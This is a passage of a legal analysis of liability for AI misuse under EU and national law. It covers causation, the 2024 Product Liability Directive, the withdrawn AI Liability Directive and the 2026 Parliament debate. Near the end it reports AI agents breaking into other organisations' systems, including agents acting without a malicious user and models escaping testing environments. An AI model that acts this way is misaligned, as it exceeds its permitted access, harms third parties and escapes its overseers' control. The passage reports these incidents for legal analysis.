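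The police were liable even though they had not supplied the guns and the killer had acted deliberately, because the permit rules existed to keep guns away from people like him. The case is therefore the best European precedent for a victim whose attacker got past a legally required safeguard. However, liability was based on fault, and the police had information about this particular man, whereas a chatbot's developer usually knows nothing about a user's state of mind.

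Common-law systems, such as Ireland's, recognize a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it replaces the defendant's conduct as the legal cause of the harm. A deliberate crime often qualifies, but generally not if the defendant had a duty to guard against that very crime. For example, a locksmith who fits a faulty lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in because of it.

### Whether national causation rules can defeat Article 13(1)

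Article 13(1) of the 2024 Directive preserves the developer's full liability when a third party contributes to the damage, but only if the defect "caused" that damage. Developers can argue that a national court must therefore find legal causation first. If the court holds that the attack broke the causal chain, the defect did not legally cause the damage and the article does not apply. Neither the Directive nor its predecessor defines causation, and the European Law Institute confirms that member states may use their own concepts.

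In response, the victim can first cite *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017). A Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that national rules of evidence must not undermine the effectiveness of the product liability regime. French courts could accept serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, because requiring proof from medical research would have made many claims impossible. According to the European Law Institute, national concepts of legal causation must not undermine the regime's effectiveness either.

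That argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond the case, which concerned proof and in which nobody had intervened between the vaccine and the illness. Effectiveness also does not always favour the claimant. In the same judgment, the Court prohibited any rule under which certain predetermined facts would automatically establish causation, because the burden of proof rests on the victim.

A competition case, *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), is more relevant. A subsidiary of Austria's federal railways had bought lifts and escalators from companies that were outside a cartel but had raised their prices because the cartel kept the market price high. The subsidiary claimed more than €1.8 million from the cartel's members. Austrian law denied such claims under both the adequacy theory and the protective purpose test, because the outsiders had set their prices independently. The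 Court of Justice held that national law could not categorically exclude liability for that reason. The cartel's members were liable if, in the circumstances, the cartel was apt to make outsiders raise their prices and its members could not ignore this.

If the same reasoning applies to defective products, a national rule that every deliberate attack breaks the causal chain is incompatible with EU law. A developer can object that the cartel victim's right came directly from the EU treaties and that the Court wanted to deter cartels, while the 2024 Directive seeks a fair apportionment of risk. But the Directive's text supports the same conclusion. Recital 55's example of an attacker who exploits a vulnerability would be meaningless if such an attack always broke the chain. Article 15 also prevents national law from limiting or excluding a business's liability to the victim, although a developer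 would say that it applies only where liability already exists.

Courts could accept the victim's argument and still require legal causation. Suppose the attacker in Case A drives off to celebrate the attack and runs over a pedestrian. The security flaw is a factual cause of that accident too, but it would be absurd to hold the developer liable for it under Article 13(1). The better view is that national courts may still examine whether the damage resulted from the danger that made the product defective, but may not reject a claim merely because the third party acted deliberately. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

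### Harm through another person's decision

Software often causes harm by influencing what people do. The European Law Institute discusses cases in which a victim or third party directly causes the harm but software instigated the decision, such as a suicide that an AI system suggested. It concludes that neither the old directive nor the new one addresses such cases, so the answer depends on national law.

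The Institute also cites a guiding principle from a 2020 study by the Austrian lawyers Wendehorst and Duller. It treats another person's foreseeable reaction to software as part of the software's operation, which the law must take into account when assessing safety and liability. The principle covers recommender systems and people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but not risks that arise merely from displayed content, such as bad advice in a video or an e-book.

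The principle is not law, and it fits some kinds of misuse better than others. It would support a claim against the developer of a chatbot that talked a disturbed user into an attack. In Case C, the user had already decided to attack the stranger and wanted help. He was reacting to the chatbot when he followed its advice, but not when he decided to attack.

The presumptions of a causal link in Article 10(3) and (4) help mainly with the facts. If the attacker in Case A has left few traces, a court can presume that he came in through the flaw, either because such flaws typically lead to such attacks or because it is likely that he did and proof is excessively difficult. Whether a deliberate attack breaks the chain is a question of law, and the Directive's recitals describe these presumptions as "presumptions of fact". They can still affect the legal test, because a defect that typically leads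 to a certain kind of damage is, almost by definition, generally apt to cause it. A victim who satisfies Article 10(3) has therefore largely proved adequacy, but the defendant can still argue that the attacker's free decision broke the chain.

### Cases A and C in Germany, France and the Netherlands

If the agent in Case A is defective, the victim should succeed in all three countries. A German court would find the attack predictable and would have little reason to treat the attacker as its sole "master", because the defect was the agent's vulnerability to such attackers. In France, the developer would have to show *force majeure*, and an attack that better security would have stopped is not irresistible. A Dutch court would probably attribute the injury to the developer under Article 6:98, because the liability exists to protect people's safety and the victim suffered bodily harm.

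Case C is harder, particularly in Germany. The developer would cite the footway case and argue that the chatbot merely gave a determined man an opportunity. But the lorry driver could not have stopped the other motorists and had no duty to try, whereas the developer could have built in the safeguard and was legally required to. If the safeguard was meant to prevent violence against others, the victim has the better argument. The French result should be the same as in Case A, because violent misuse of a chatbot is foreseeable and, with the safeguard in place, can be resisted. In the Netherlands, the victim would rely on the Alphen judgment. The developer could reply that it had no warning about this user. That is no defence to strict liability, but it might affect what harm a court thinks it can reasonably attribute to the developer.

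The developer's most promising defence in Case C is to dispute factual causation. The missing safeguard made no difference if the chatbot told the attacker only what he could have found with a search engine, or if he would have attacked the stranger anyway and caused the same injuries. The victim can ask the court to presume otherwise, but the attacker's search history could be enough to rebut the presumption.

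## Fault claims and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A victim who has no claim under the 2024 Directive must turn to fault liability under national law. In Case B, there is no claim under the Directive because the chatbot was not defective. The father who transferred his savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice suffered only financial loss, which the Directive does not cover. Companies cannot claim under it either. The Directive makes only manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain liable, so a claim against someone who merely used the AI system, such as an owner in Case A who neglected a security update, is usually based on fault.

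### Fault liability in Germany

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently and unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay compensation. The claim against the attacker is easy to establish, but the developer is liable only if it should have done more to prevent the attack. The victim must also prove causation, including the adequacy and protective purpose tests.

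German courts impose a general duty on anyone who creates a danger to take the precautions that are necessary and reasonable to protect others from it. The duty can cover other people's crimes if they are likely enough. Drivers, for example, must secure their parked cars against unauthorised use. The duty does not cover every conceivable accident. For manufacturers, the courts have divided it into safe design, careful production, adequate instructions and monitoring of the product after release. Monitoring is especially relevant to AI misuse, because a developer that learns of a new way around its safeguards may have to act even if the chatbot was safe enough when it was released.

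The victim does not always have to prove carelessness. In 1968, the BGH decided the case of a farmer whose chickens had died of fowl pest after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. It held that once the claimant proves that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer, the manufacturer must show that it was not at fault. German fault liability for defective products is therefore close to strict liability. But the victim must still prove a failure to monitor.

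It does not help in Case B either. In a 2009 case about airbags, the BGH held that the safety the public may expect of a product and the manufacturer's duty of care generally follow the same objective standards. If the chatbot's safeguards were good enough for the 2024 Directive, the developer has probably not breached its duty to design a safe product. The victim would need to show some other carelessness, for instance that the developer had received a credible report that this user was planning an attack but had left his account open. The developer would then be in a similar position to the Dutch police in the Alphen case, who had information about the killer.

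Purely financial loss is a greater problem, because section 823(1) does not protect a person's wealth as such. Section 823(2) covers financial loss, but only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim. The fraudster with the cloned voice broke the law against fraud, but the developer of the voice software did so only if it knowingly helped him. Whether the AI Act's duties count as such protective laws is unsettled. The father would have a better chance in France, where Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires compensation for any damage caused by fault.

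A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image has a stronger claim in Germany than the father, because the courts treat the general right of personality as one of the "other rights" in section 823(1) and award money for serious violations. She would still have to show that the developer of the image generator breached a duty and that the breach led to the image.

### Disclosure and the presumed causal link

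The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped with that kind of proof. It would have applied to fault claims over damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. It would have covered claims by companies and every kind of loss that national law compensates, and let member states keep rules more generous to claimants.

Article 3 would have let a court order the developer or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, even before the victim had sued, if the victim had already asked for the evidence and been refused, and had presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could order disclosure from someone other than the defendant only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and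 proportionate, and to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted that presumption.

Article 4 told courts to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, which the claimant had to prove unless the court presumed it under Article 3;
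- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault had influenced the output;
- the claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

Further conditions depended on the system and the defendant. If the defendant had developed a high-risk system, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements counted, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The presumption applied to a user of such a system only if the user had ignored the instructions or fed it irrelevant data. It did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For all other systems, it applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult. Private users were exempt from the presumption unless they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating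 conditions when required and able to do so. Every defendant could rebut the presumption.

### Why it would have changed little for misuse

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so the victims in Cases B and C could not have used Article 3. The 2024 Directive's disclosure rule is broader because it covers every kind of product.

The presumption in Article 4 would not have helped much either. In Case C, the developer left out a safeguard, the chatbot gave the attacker advice, and the attacker injured the stranger. The presumption would have linked the missing safeguard to the advice, but that link is seldom the main difficulty. The developer will argue instead that the attacker could have found the same advice with a search engine, or that the attacker's free decision broke the causal chain. The first argument concerns the link between output and damage, which the claimant would still have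 had to prove. The second concerns legal causation, and recital 10 left the definition of causality to national law.

Recital 15 might have excluded Cases B and C altogether. Under it, there was "no need to cover liability claims" where a human assessment and a human act caused the damage and the AI system only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The reason was that claimants can then trace the damage to a human act without explaining the AI system, so proof is no harder than usual. The attackers in both cases asked for advice, considered it and acted on it.

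That reasoning works if the victim sues the attacker, or if a patient sues a doctor who followed an AI system's advice. It works badly if the victim sues the developer, because the victim then has to explain how the developer's omission led to the injury through the system's output. A victim could also have pointed out that the articles contained no such exclusion. But the recital did not distinguish between defendants, and developers would have relied on it.

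In Case B, the victim's claim would still have failed because there was no breach of duty. In Case C, the victim could have met the first two conditions of Article 4 if the safeguard was meant to prevent violence. The victim would then have faced the same dispute over the attacker's decision as under existing law.

The proposal would have been more useful where the output itself does the harm. The woman in the fake image could have relied on the presumption, because the image is clearly not advice. So could a company whose machines an attacker wrecked through an insecure AI agent, if causation was excessively difficult to prove. Neither would normally have a claim under the 2024 Directive. These are real gaps, but they are much narrower than the debate over the proposal suggests.

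### How the proposal failed

In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. In its proposal for the directive, the Commission said that products which might justify such a regime were not yet widely available, and it deferred the question to a review five years after transposition.

The negotiations paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act. *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the proposal, reports that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested an impact study, which appeared in September 2024. The study proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and turning it into a regulation on liability for software in general. A regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly in every member state.

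The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal rather than broaden it. Its reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that the decision meant a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies.

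Parliament was divided. On 20 May 2025, its Internal Market Committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The vote came three months after the Commission's announcement, but the committee's rapporteur had already called the directive premature and unnecessary in January. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and it took effect on 6 October with a notice in the Official Journal, the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). In December, the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

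Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had given the committee further reasons in April. Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, quotes her as saying that member states implement directives in different ways and that she preferred regulations. She also wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules. Her point about directives is a fair criticism of a text that left fault, causation and damage to 27 legal systems. But it supports adopting a regulation instead, as the impact study had recommended, whereas the withdrawal left those 27 systems unchanged.

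### The dispute over a new law

The debate revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

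On 22 October, the European Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg, and much of the argument was about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

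Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has made the best legal argument for a new law. He points out that fines under the Act may punish a company but do not compensate its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when a system acts autonomously (summarised in Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). Supporters can also cite the Commission's 2022 estimate that harmonised rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market, mainly by reducing legal uncertainty for companies. A small firm that sells in several countries cannot easily find out how each country's courts will treat an AI system.

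Opponents point to the rules the EU already has. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, co-led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. She said that the Act was a full rulebook and accused Socialists and Greens of living on a "different planet". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has repeatedly said the Act is sufficient for autonomous agents, including at a summit in Dublin in October. Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in the plenary debate, said that national governments had been very reluctant to take the directive forward, and that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already covered certain aspects of liability.

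The AI Act is a weak answer to Benifei because it does not give victims compensation. The 2024 Directive is a better answer. Although it does not yet apply to any product, it gives victims of bodily injury more than the withdrawn proposal would have, since they need not prove fault. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a liberal MEP went further in January 2025 and said that existing law covered every known case. That is true only in the sense that victims can nearly always bring some claim under national law. The father with the cloned voice, for example, can sue the developer in Germany, but he will probably lose.

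The incidents with agents are weaker evidence for a law on misuse than the debate implies. No malicious user told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no wrongdoer outside the company whose decision could have broken the causal chain. The obstacles were instead that the victim was a company and that the 2024 Directive does not cover a model that its developer has only tested and never released. A law on testing would close that last gap but would not help the victims in Cases B and C. They would need a rule on when a developer is liable for a user's deliberate act. The 2022 proposal avoided that question, and few of the politicians now calling for the proposal's return have discussed it.

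Some supporters want to go further than the old proposal. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither the proposal nor the 2024 Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and recommended a separate strict liability regime (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). Under such a regime, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation, and ordinary chatbots would again fall outside it.

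The Commission has not made a new proposal. In November 2026, Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on chatbots that harm children. Its *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) recalled the Commission's promise to assess whether a new proposal was needed. Svenja Hahn, a member of the group, had supported the withdrawal in 2025 because she considered product liability and national law sufficient. The seminar was mainly about the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would require providers to keep children away from chatbot features likely to make them emotionally dependent. A child whom a chatbot harms directly is in a different position from the stranger in Case B, because no attacker comes between the product and the injury.

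The next fixed date is December 2030, the deadline for the Commission to evaluate the 2024 Directive and report to Parliament and the Council. The report must cover, among other things, the availability of product liability insurance. The Commission may have few judgments on AI to draw on, since the Directive applies only to new products and such lawsuits are slow. In the *Sanofi* vaccine case, for example, the claimant sued in 2006 and the Court of Justice ruled in 2017.
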